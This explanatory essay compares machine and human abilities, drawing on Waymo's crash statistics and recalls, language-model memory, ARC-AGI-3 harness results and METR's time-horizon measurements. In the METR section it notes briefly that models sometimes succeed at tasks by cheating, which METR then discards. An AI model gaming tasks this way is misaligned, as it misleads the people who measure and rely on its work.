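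Very fast machines may also succeed without abilities that people consider essential to a task. One commenter on Korzekwa's study noted that a large army of Stalkers, a type of soldier, would normally lose to a large army of Immortals but can win if the player controls every Stalker precisely enough. A player who can do that needs to scout, plan and respond to the opponent's choices much less. Korzekwa concluded that either AI could already plan and balance priorities, or some tasks that seem to require these abilities don't require much of them.

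## Driverless cars: wide sensing and rare situations

AlphaStar's view of the whole map has a rough counterpart on the road. A driver sees sharply only where their eyes are pointing, and has to keep choosing between the windscreen, the mirrors and the pavement. The driverless taxis of Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, sense every direction at once. Cameras pick up colour and shape, so the software can read signs and traffic lights. Radar sends out radio waves and works out an object's distance and speed from the echo, even in fog. Lidar does something similar with pulses of laser light, and gives a detailed three-dimensional picture by day or night. The calculation behind it is simple:

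distance = speed of light × time until the echo returns / 2

A pulse sent from the car to a cyclist 30 metres away returns in 200 billionths of a second. The car takes much longer to respond, because its software must work out what the object is and where it is going, and then the brakes must act.

The bigger gain is probably that the car monitors the road continuously. At 30 miles an hour a car covers 13.4 metres a second, so a driver who glances at a phone for two seconds travels 27 metres without seeing the road. Even an attentive driver would have nearly seven more metres to stop if they noticed a child half a second sooner. It's less clear how many kinds of sensor a car needs. Tesla relies on cameras alone, while Waymo argues that only a mixture of sensors is safe at scale, according to BriefTea's *Waymo expands robotaxi service before Tesla's Cybercab launch*.

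### 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo estimates that, compared with average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that seriously injured or killed someone. These figures include crashes that were the other driver's fault.

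| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle alone | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's crashes, compared with about a sixth of human drivers' crashes. Presumably other drivers ran into the Waymo in many of them, and good sensors can't do much to prevent that.

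Some of the advantage doesn't come from sensing. Waymo names speeding, drink and distraction among the main causes of fatal crashes, and a computer doesn't need better sensing to avoid the first two. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and put the company's software in the place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, which is roughly what one would expect of any driver who obeys the rules. It avoided 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. This second result is better evidence for the value of sensing and quick reactions, though some of the drivers replaced may have been drunk or distracted too.

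### Who the human driver is

Waymo builds its human comparison from police-reported crashes and estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties. It counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways (motorways). Crashes are more common in dense districts, so Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most.

It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each car has had one crash in 100 miles. A comparison that used the first figure for people and the second for Waymo would make Waymo's cars look twice as dangerous as they are.

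The last adjustment favours Waymo. Police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes, so the company raises the figure for human drivers by nearly half. Without that correction, the 82% would be about 74%. Some correction is clearly right, because companies that run driverless cars must report every crash with an alleged injury. But nobody knows how well a national estimate fits these five cities.

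The human benchmark is therefore an average of all drivers, including those who are drunk, exhausted or texting. A minority of dangerous drivers raises the average crash rate, so the median driver probably crashes less often than average, and a careful professional less often still. For simulations, Waymo uses a stricter standard, a model of a sober driver who is already looking at the hazard. It can't calculate a real crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state. An insurance study of 25 million Waymo miles tested whether newer vehicles explained the gap between Waymo and human drivers. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models, so the age of the car explains very little. How Waymo would compare with the best human drivers is still unknown.

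Hawkins reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. According to Quartz (2026), analysts have reservations because the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand, and because catastrophic crashes are rare. Waymo accepts that its cars haven't yet driven far enough to give a separate result on deaths. Its figures include hardly any driving in snow and don't adjust for the time of day, although people crash more late at night.

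The percentages also depend heavily on how often people crash in each city. Waymo had 90% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in San Francisco, but only 65% fewer in Los Angeles. Its own rates were fairly close, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles, while the human rate was 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles.

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. Companies report many small bumps, so its researchers had to decide which crashes would have ended up in police records if people had been driving. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* counts 22% of 736 crashes across several companies, 64 of them involving Waymo cars in driverless operation. Over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than people did, according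 to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin its rate was higher than people's, perhaps because it had driven few miles there. The overall gap is smaller than in Waymo's own analysis, but the IIHS also counted crashes in which nobody was hurt. In both comparisons, the cars did much better than the average driver on the roads they used.

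### The bicycle prediction

AI Impacts used driverless cars to illustrate the uneven-skills argument, which holds that a machine will be far better than people at some skills by the time it is adequate at all of them. It suggested that by the time regulators could trust a car on any road, the car might already be "very much better than humans at noticing bicycles", and that cyclists' safety might then jump as such cars spread.

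The part about ability looks right so far. Waymo's cars had nine crashes that injured cyclists, where human drivers would have been expected to have 65. Because nine is a small number, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 74% to 94%, but even 74% would be a large improvement. Injuries to cyclists fell about as much as injuries to everyone else, so the figures don't show that the cars are especially good at avoiding cyclists. Crashes are also an indirect measure of how well a car notices cyclists, because a car that kept its distance from every cyclist would also hit fewer of them.

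Driverless cars haven't brought a jump in road safety, and may never. Suppose their share of a city's driving grows by two percentage points each year, and they injure 86% fewer cyclists per mile than the drivers they replace. The number of cyclists injured in the city then falls each year by about 1.7% of its original level. How quickly cyclists as a group become safer depends on how fast the fleet grows, even if every car in it is far safer than a human driver from its first day.

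### Floodwater, hand signals and cones

In April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph speed limit came to a flooded stretch that it could not safely cross. Its sensors detected the water, but the car slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator.

Other failures also look more like poor judgement than poor sensing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off while its red lights were still flashing. Waymo updated the software, but most of the violations now under investigation happened after the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The same report mentions a car that followed a police officer's directions at a junction and had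 a collision after something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Most people would have assumed the officer was still there.

Roadworks on freeways caused the most trouble. On 19 April five Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into a construction zone. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a passenger who wrote that the car "blasted through cones".

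Five cars did this on one day and seven on another. Waymo's cars run much the same software and tend to make the same mistake, whereas a confusing closure that fools one human driver may not fool the next. Waymo can also give them all the same correction. It updated the 3,871 affected cars between 16 and 29 June, and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

Despite the correction, Waymo's cars had eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 5 November three cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to overtake highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and went briefly onto the shoulder. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo from the state's freeways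 on 11 November, calling its operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety", and the company then stopped freeway rides across the country (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 19 November it filed two recalls, one for closed lanes and one for hand signals, which appear to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 cars.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes, so these incidents would not have appeared in its crash record even if it had included freeways. An average over hundreds of millions of miles mostly measures ordinary driving. A car could handle ordinary driving very well and still be worse than a learner driver in a situation it meets once in a million miles.

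Waymo argues that its size helps with rare events. It equates its 270 million miles with over 300 human lifetimes of driving, or roughly 900,000 miles each. An event that happens once in a million miles would come up about once in a person's life, while the fleet would already have met it about 270 times. Parallel capacity and shared memory give the fleet this advantage, but the autumn's incidents suggest that engineers can't always turn a few dozen examples into a dependable rule. The fleet also keeps moving into new places, where its cars meet situations "they have no script to handle", in the words of The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

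### Permission by place, road and weather

Regulators and Waymo introduced driverless cars in stages. Driverless taxis might have arrived all at once if regulators had waited until the cars could cope with everything. California issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. Thirty-six companies hold the first kind and six have received the second, according to a California State Assembly document. Waymo got the state's first driverless testing permit in October 2018, and Hawkins (2018) reported that the company would limit those cars to five towns around its headquarters.

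Waymo's public service began in Phoenix in 2020, but its freeway rides in California began only in late 2025, when passengers could first travel the 45 miles from San Francisco to San Jose's airport (Police1). Until 21 November 2025, Waymo could operate mainly on the San Francisco Peninsula, in San Jose and within the city of Los Angeles, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. The DMV then added areas including San Diego, but a second regulator also had to approve the expansion and did so on 14 August 2026 (CPUC, 2026). San Diego opened to the public in September, together with Denver and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The nine months between the two approvals may reflect paperwork more than any shortcoming in the cars, so permission is an imperfect measure of ability. Denver also has snowy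 winters, and Waymo's crash record provides almost no evidence about such conditions.

Restrictions can also come back. After the flood, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off fast roads that were likely to be flooded. Local emergency officials in California may now close an area to driverless cars during an incident, according to Sierra Daily News.

People also supply some of the judgement that the cars lack. In an unusual situation, a Waymo car can request information from a remote worker while its software goes on driving. This partly makes up for the fact that a human driver can't be given a computer's speed, since a car that needs human judgement only occasionally can use its own sensing and reactions the rest of the time. This fails when the software doesn't detect that it needs help, as may have happened with the cones.

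Driverless cars have passed human level in some conditions but not others, so there is no single date on which they did it. On mapped city streets, they were well ahead of the average driver by the time Waymo had driven 56 million miles. A peer-reviewed study at that point found 85% fewer serious injuries (eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*). In late 2026, eight years after the first Californian permit, the cars were still making mistakes at freeway roadworks that few people would make.

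At the end of November 2026, Waymo's only remedy for closed lanes was to stay off freeways. Its city-street service continued, and it was testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel. The DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the ban, and has given no timetable.

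## Language models: fast reading and large memory

Waymo's cars share what they learn, but its engineers had only a few dozen closed lanes to learn from. Developers of language models have far more material because people have written so much. Their models also read faster than any person can, although the models' other abilities have often lagged behind.

### Two kinds of memory

A language model's first kind of memory is in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. During training, the model predicts the next token of a text, and software adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more likely. After trillions of predictions, the weights hold much of what the texts contained, though not as sentences that can be looked up. The model can usually reproduce a fact that appeared on thousands of pages, but it may garble one that appeared only once, or produce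 something plausible but false.

The second kind is the context window, the text that the model can take into account at once. This includes the user's question, any accompanying documents, and the model's own earlier replies. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, has a window of a million tokens, or roughly 1,500 A4 pages, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. By comparison, a person's working memory holds four or five items. Before writing each token, the model can use all the text in the window through a process called attention, which scores the earlier tokens for relevance and draws mostly on those with the highest scores.

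Leading American companies rarely publish how much text they train their models on. Alibaba says it trained its 2025 model Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, or 27 trillion words. Someone who read for two hours a day at 240 words a minute would read about 740 million words in 70 years. At that rate, reading Qwen3's training text would take about 37,000 lifetimes.

A model's stored knowledge doesn't always improve as much as its other abilities. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes Claude Opus 5 as good enough for most programmers, but worse than the more expensive Claude Fable 5 at recalling facts and more likely to make them up.

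### Reading is much faster than writing

Genewein and colleagues remark that models take in several books in seconds. If that means, say, three books of 100,000 words each in ten seconds, a model reads 30,000 words a second, about 7,500 times as fast as a person reading 240 words a minute.

Language models write more slowly than they read. Artificial Analysis measured Fable 5.2 at 103 tokens a second, or about 4,600 words a minute, which is nearly 40 times as fast as an advanced typist. An optional fast mode is up to 2.5 times as fast and costs twice as much, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

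The difference comes from the order of the work. All the words of a document exist before the model starts reading, so a computer can process many of them in parallel. When the model writes, each token depends on the one before, so it has to produce them one at a time. Reading therefore benefits from a computer's parallel capacity, while writing depends on its serial speed. The limits on length are also lopsided. Claude Fable 5 could take in up to a million tokens but write only 128,000 in reply, according to *Behold Mythos!*

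A model that writes quickly can still take a long time to answer. In Artificial Analysis' tests, Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting took nearly four minutes to begin its answer, because it first wrote out its reasoning at length. At its usual writing speed, it would have produced about 18,000 words of reasoning in that time. It averaged 44 minutes per task in Artificial Analysis' main set of tests, compared with a median of 13 minutes for similar models. The extra reasoning doesn't always improve the results. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that the model scored lower on one programming test at its highest setting than at the next one down, which was cheaper.

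### Where breadth beats expertise

Nobody can read everything published in neuroscience, so predicting the results of its experiments is a good test of whether a model's wide reading helps. Luo and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. They took summaries of real studies and made a second version of each with a different but plausible result. Fifteen language models and 171 neuroscientists then had to pick the real one. A model's choice was the version to which it assigned the higher probability, word by word.

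The models were right 81.4% of the time on average, and the neuroscientists 63.4%. Guessing would give 50%. Of the fifth of human answers that came from people who rated their own expertise highest, only 66.2% were right. The researchers looked for signs that the models had memorised the studies and found none. The models also did much worse when they saw only the sentences with the results, so they were using the background and methods as well. Choosing between two finished summaries is very different from designing an experiment, but wide reading seems to help more with this task than years of specialist training.

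*OpenScholar* (Asai et al., 2024) tested a language model that reads papers after it is asked a question. A program searches 45 million scientific papers, gives the model the relevant passages, and has it write an answer with references. Scientists compared these answers with answers written by other experts. They preferred the program's answer 70% of the time when it used OpenAI's GPT-4o, but preferred GPT-4o's answer only 32% of the time when it answered from its weights alone. Since the model was the same, the improvement came from the search and the software around it. The scientists' preference also partly reflects how much an answer covers, which favours a program that can go through dozens of papers in a minute.

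Humanity's Last Exam tests knowledge from many more fields. Specialists in subjects from classics to chemistry wrote its 2,500 difficult questions. When the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI introduced it in early 2025, the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools.

The rise is real, but the first and latest scores are not quite comparable. The exam's makers had removed questions that the models of the time could answer, so the first scores were bound to be low. Tools also raise scores. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 64.7% with tools and 56.8% without them. The tools included web search and the ability to run programs, according to *Humanity’s Last Exam*, a summary of Anthropic's tests. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam and discounted answers that the model appeared to have copied from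 such a source. So most of the improvement since early 2025 came from the models' own knowledge and reasoning, and tools added about eight points.

It is hard to say when models passed human level on this exam, because a specialist might answer the questions in one narrow field and hardly any of the others. By late 2026 the best models were almost certainly ahead of any single person across the whole exam, but they could still be behind a specialist in a particular field. The ranking of the models also varies by task. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 57.2% with tools. This was below Mythos Preview's score from the spring, although Astra was far ahead of earlier models in learning unfamiliar games.

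### What a large memory doesn't provide

A model may fail to use what is in its context window. In *NoLiMa* (2025), Modarressi and colleagues hid one relevant sentence in a long text and asked a question that shared no important words with it. For example, the sentence might say that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question would ask who had been to Dresden, where the opera house is. GPT-4o answered 99.3% of the questions correctly with short texts but 69.7% with texts of 32,000 tokens, a small fraction of what current context windows can hold.

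The arithmetic of attention suggests one reason. A model turns relevance scores into shares of attention with an exponential function. If one token scores *d* points higher than each of *n* equally irrelevant ones, its share is

share = e<sup>*d*</sup> / (e<sup>*d*</sup> + *n*)

If the relevant token scores ten points higher than the others, it gets 96% of the attention among a thousand others, but only about 2% among a million. Real models run many attention processes in parallel and can learn larger score gaps, so this drop isn't inevitable.

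Newer models handle long inputs better. One test fills a million-token window with a list of links and asks the model to trace routes through them. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 68.1% and its successor, Claude Mythos 5, scored 79.4%. Both scores are far beyond what a person could achieve from memory, though a simple program would make no mistakes. OpenAI still wrote in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) that a fuller window "can slightly impair performance".

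Models also learn little that lasts. Developers normally stop changing the weights before release, so a model corrected in one conversation will make the same mistake in the next unless software has saved the correction and puts it back into the context window. Notes are the usual substitute for lasting learning. When Anthropic let models keep files while playing the card game Slay the Spire, the notes improved Fable 5's results three times as much as they improved Opus 4.8's. Notes work well for facts and plans, but it's less clear that they can replace practice, since a person who has read good notes on playing the violin still can't play it.

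Training a language model takes a huge amount of text. A child of 13 has typically heard or read fewer than 100 million words, according to the organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train models on human-sized amounts of language. Qwen3 was trained on 27 trillion words, at least 270,000 times as many. The comparison is a little unfair to the model, because it also learns law, chemistry and dozens of languages, and because the child can also learn by seeing and touching things. Still, a 13-year-old can hold a conversation and reason about new situations after learning from far fewer words. Machines can make up for learning inefficiently from text because so much of it exists and they read it so fast.

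### Learning a game without instructions

ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-3, the latest in its series of puzzle tests, to measure learning that doesn't depend on stored knowledge. Each puzzle is a small video game on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares, with no words or familiar symbols. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. The first level is easy, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The game waits for each move, so quick reactions don't help.

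The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) sets out how the scoring works. If a typical person who completed a level needed *h* moves and the AI needed *a*, the AI's score for that level is

level score = (*h* / *a*)<sup>2</sup>

with a cap slightly above 100%. An AI that needs twice as many moves as the person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels score nothing. ARC Prize usually stops a model once it has made five times as many moves as the typical person, to save money.

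Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished. The claim that people can solve 100% of the games is therefore about the testers as a group. OpenAI estimated from the records that the average tester would score 48% on the 25 public games, because many people got stuck.

In March 2026 every leading model scored below 1% on the 55 games that ARC Prize uses for official results. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 came first with 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* later reported a score of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in the summer, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around it.

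### The same model with two memories

Software of this kind is called a harness. It passes the state of the game to the model, sends the model's moves back, and controls what the model can see of its earlier turns. ARC Prize keeps its standard harness plain so that every company's model plays under the same conditions. The instructions tell the model that it is playing a game and should try to win, and that "your entire reply will be carried to the next turn". The model can therefore use anything it writes in its reply as a note to itself.

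The harness discarded the private reasoning that GPT-5.6 Sol produced before each reply. OpenAI found that the model therefore had to work out the game afresh on every move, using only its old moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI's version kept the private reasoning from one move to the next and had the model summarise the record when it grew too long, which is called compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text, presumably because it no longer repeated its own thinking.

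ARC Prize then added a second official set-up, the provider adapter, which lets each company's model use memory features of this kind. ARC Prize reports Astra's scores under both set-ups, at each level of reasoning effort, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
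| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two famous numbers come from different rows. The adapter raised the score by 36 points at the maximum effort setting and by 45 points at the high setting. With the adapter, effort made little difference to the score, and the lowest score was still 34 points above the highest score without it.

The bottom row casts doubt on the idea that Astra's remembered reasoning made the difference. If the model does no private reasoning at that setting, the adapter has none to preserve, yet the score still rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. Compaction may explain much of the gain, or the adapter may differ from the standard harness in some other important way. ARC Prize could find out by running the model with each feature alone.

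The experiment shows that poor memory can hide an ability. Astra's weights were the same throughout, so it could already work out the games, but with the standard harness it often failed to carry its discoveries forward. A model receives the grid as numbers, while a person sees a picture, and *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) attributes the games' difficulty more to perception than to planning. That may be true of other models, but perception can't have been Astra's main obstacle, because the adapter didn't give it a picture.

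Which score is fairer depends on what one wants to know. ARC Prize points out that the standard harness supplies everything needed to solve the games, and thinks a future AGI should manage with it. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the higher score largely to the software. But the human testers could remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so a model that loses its reasoning after every move is at a disadvantage. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who designed the test, accepts general-purpose memory settings available to any customer, but not software made for the benchmark. He acknowledged that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue".

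Memory at this level only removes a disadvantage, but Astra, with the adapter and maximum effort, used fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. Its speed may have helped, because the scoring rules count moves and not thinking. A model can examine many possible plans before it presses a key, while a tester in a 90-minute session will often just try something. Separating speed from skill would require limiting how much Astra could think per move. The row with no reasoning effort comes closest to such a test, and its 96.7% suggests that long deliberation wasn't essential. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) cautions that using as few moves as a person doesn't mean that the model formed the same ideas about the game.

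Astra's 99.9% run still cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

### Six months from under 1%

On the official games, the best score went from 0.5% to above the typical successful player in about six months. ARC Prize calls Astra "a noticeable step-function change". The change is abrupt partly because the scoring formula squares the ratio of a person's moves to the model's. A model that went from needing ten times as many moves as a person to five times as many would rise from 1% to 4%, and about two more halvings would bring it close to full marks. A model that understood half of a game's rules might complete no levels after the first and score almost nothing. ARC Prize had expected models to finish games clumsily before they learned to do so efficiently, but found that once a model understands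 a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

The harness explains another part of the rise, since some of the early failures came from a lack of memory. But it can't explain all of it, because successive OpenAI models scored 0.43%, 7.8% and 62.7% with the standard harness alone. That is a very fast rise, even for a measure that exaggerates late progress.

Astra's results also suggest that language models are not slow learners in every sense. Astra needed a vast amount of training before it could learn new games, but it then learned each one from about half as many moves as a person. It stores what it learns about a game in its context window. Playing does not change its weights, so when the game ends and the window is cleared, Astra would have to discover the rules again unless someone had saved its notes.

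## Long software and hacking tasks: how steady gains turn failure into success

People who tried ARC-AGI-3 had 90-minute sessions, but much paid work takes days or weeks, and an early mistake can ruin everything built on it. In March 2025, Kwa, West and colleagues from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, proposed measuring a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, based on how long it takes a human, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

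### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which begins by measuring how long each task takes people. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one very slow person has less influence. If one person takes one hour and another takes four hours, the task counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time somebody took while checking the task for faults.

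A model then attempts each task six times, and METR discards successes that the model got by cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. For a task that takes a person time *t*, the curve has the form

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)<sup>*b*</sup>)

where *H* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the formula gives exactly one half.

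A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models usually finish several times faster than people, mainly because they look up less and often write a program correctly in one go. That speed doesn't lengthen a model's horizon. Neither does the capacity to work in parallel, since METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. So the horizon is closer to a measure of skill than most scores in games and driving, although a model's large stored knowledge presumably helps.

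The professionals whose times METR uses have about five years' experience on average, but they start each task with no prior knowledge of it. An employee who already knew the code might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner. On the other hand, METR counts only the times of people who succeed, so a model that fails half of its 40-hour tasks isn't necessarily less reliable than the professionals.

### From two seconds to a working week

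| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | About 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

In March 2025 METR found that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at 210 days historically, but 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. In January 2026 METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error (METR, 2026).

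METR's next big update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026 and used much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models could by then finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon doubled about 16 times between GPT-2 and GPT-6 Astra, or once every five and a half months on average.

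The size of the horizon is much less certain than its growth. Most of the human times in the new set of tasks are estimates, as Faisal notes. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend while allowing for errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, so 40 hours might be 17 or 92. Counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, because an error that makes every task look twice as long also doubles every model's horizon and leaves the growth rate the same. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, though, their times would be too short and the true trend would be steeper.

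A tenfold rise in the horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were nearly equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The best models passed through most of that easy stretch between early 2024 and early 2025, which might account for some of the speed-up in those years but can't account for the rise from five hours to forty.

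### Work that no program can mark

Software could check the answers to nearly all the tasks in METR's original set. Such tasks suit reinforcement learning, which trains a model by having it attempt a task many times and strengthening whatever led to success. This method is harder to use when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

For the November update, METR added some tasks that need judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. The researchers judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But they rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier models had been "clearly below the bar". Presumably the bar was somewhat lower than what they would have used in their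 own research. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There were too few of these judgement tasks to show how quickly models are improving at them.

The technology writer Ramez Naam compared METR's horizons with data that OpenAI and Google had published on the work their own staff give to AI. At an 80% success rate, the models' horizon on this work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, according to Faisal's summary. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimated that the same models' horizons would be 33 and 41 times longer on METR's tests. Naam inferred these longer horizons from the models' scores on a general index, so the exact ratios are uncertain. Some of the staff's tasks may also have been impossible for anyone.

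Such problems probably don't explain the whole gap. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found something similar at another organisation. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of economically valuable work. A model could then have a horizon of a week on well-specified programming but a few minutes on something else, and the two horizons might reach any given length years apart.

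### A forecast that lasted seven weeks

Even people who follow the trend closely can underestimate it. On 14 January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, probably between 15 and 40. The best model at the time, Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and Cotra added a little in case progress was speeding up.

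In February METR estimated 14 and a half hours for Opus 4.6, and on 3 March it corrected a statistical mistake and lowered the figure to about 12. On 5 March Cotra (2026) withdrew the forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. No model had reached 24 hours yet, but with ten months to go, Cotra no longer found it plausible that AI would still fail half of its 24-hour tasks at the end of the year. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model's results on the 19 tasks longer than eight hours were more persuasive, as it had solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. Cotra's new guess for December was more than 100 hours. By November METR's figure was about a working week, well above the original forecast but well below the new one.

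Cotra's first forecast was wrong even though no model made a great leap. A five-hour horizon that doubles every seven months reaches 16 hours after a year, and one that doubles every 3.6 months reaches 50. The two rates are hard to tell apart in a few months of noisy data. The jump to Opus 4.6 was small by AI Impacts' formula. Going from 5 hours to 12 would have taken almost nine months at the seven-month rate, but it took two and a half, so the model was about six months early.

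### Did reasoning models bring a step?

The research group Epoch AI looked for a break in the trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures of progress, then checked how well each curve predicted results from the six months after the data it had used. Three measures showed clear acceleration: a general index of ability, METR's horizons and a mathematics index. For these the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast. (Epoch took the logarithm of METR's horizons, so a straight line there means a constant doubling time.)

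This seems better described as a change of pace, and it is too small to be a step on AI Impacts' scale. A jump worth ten years of progress, with the horizon doubling every seven months, would have multiplied the horizon more than 100,000 times. The entire rise from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, over almost three years, was about 180-fold. Over a year or two, the faster pace makes more difference than the initial jump.

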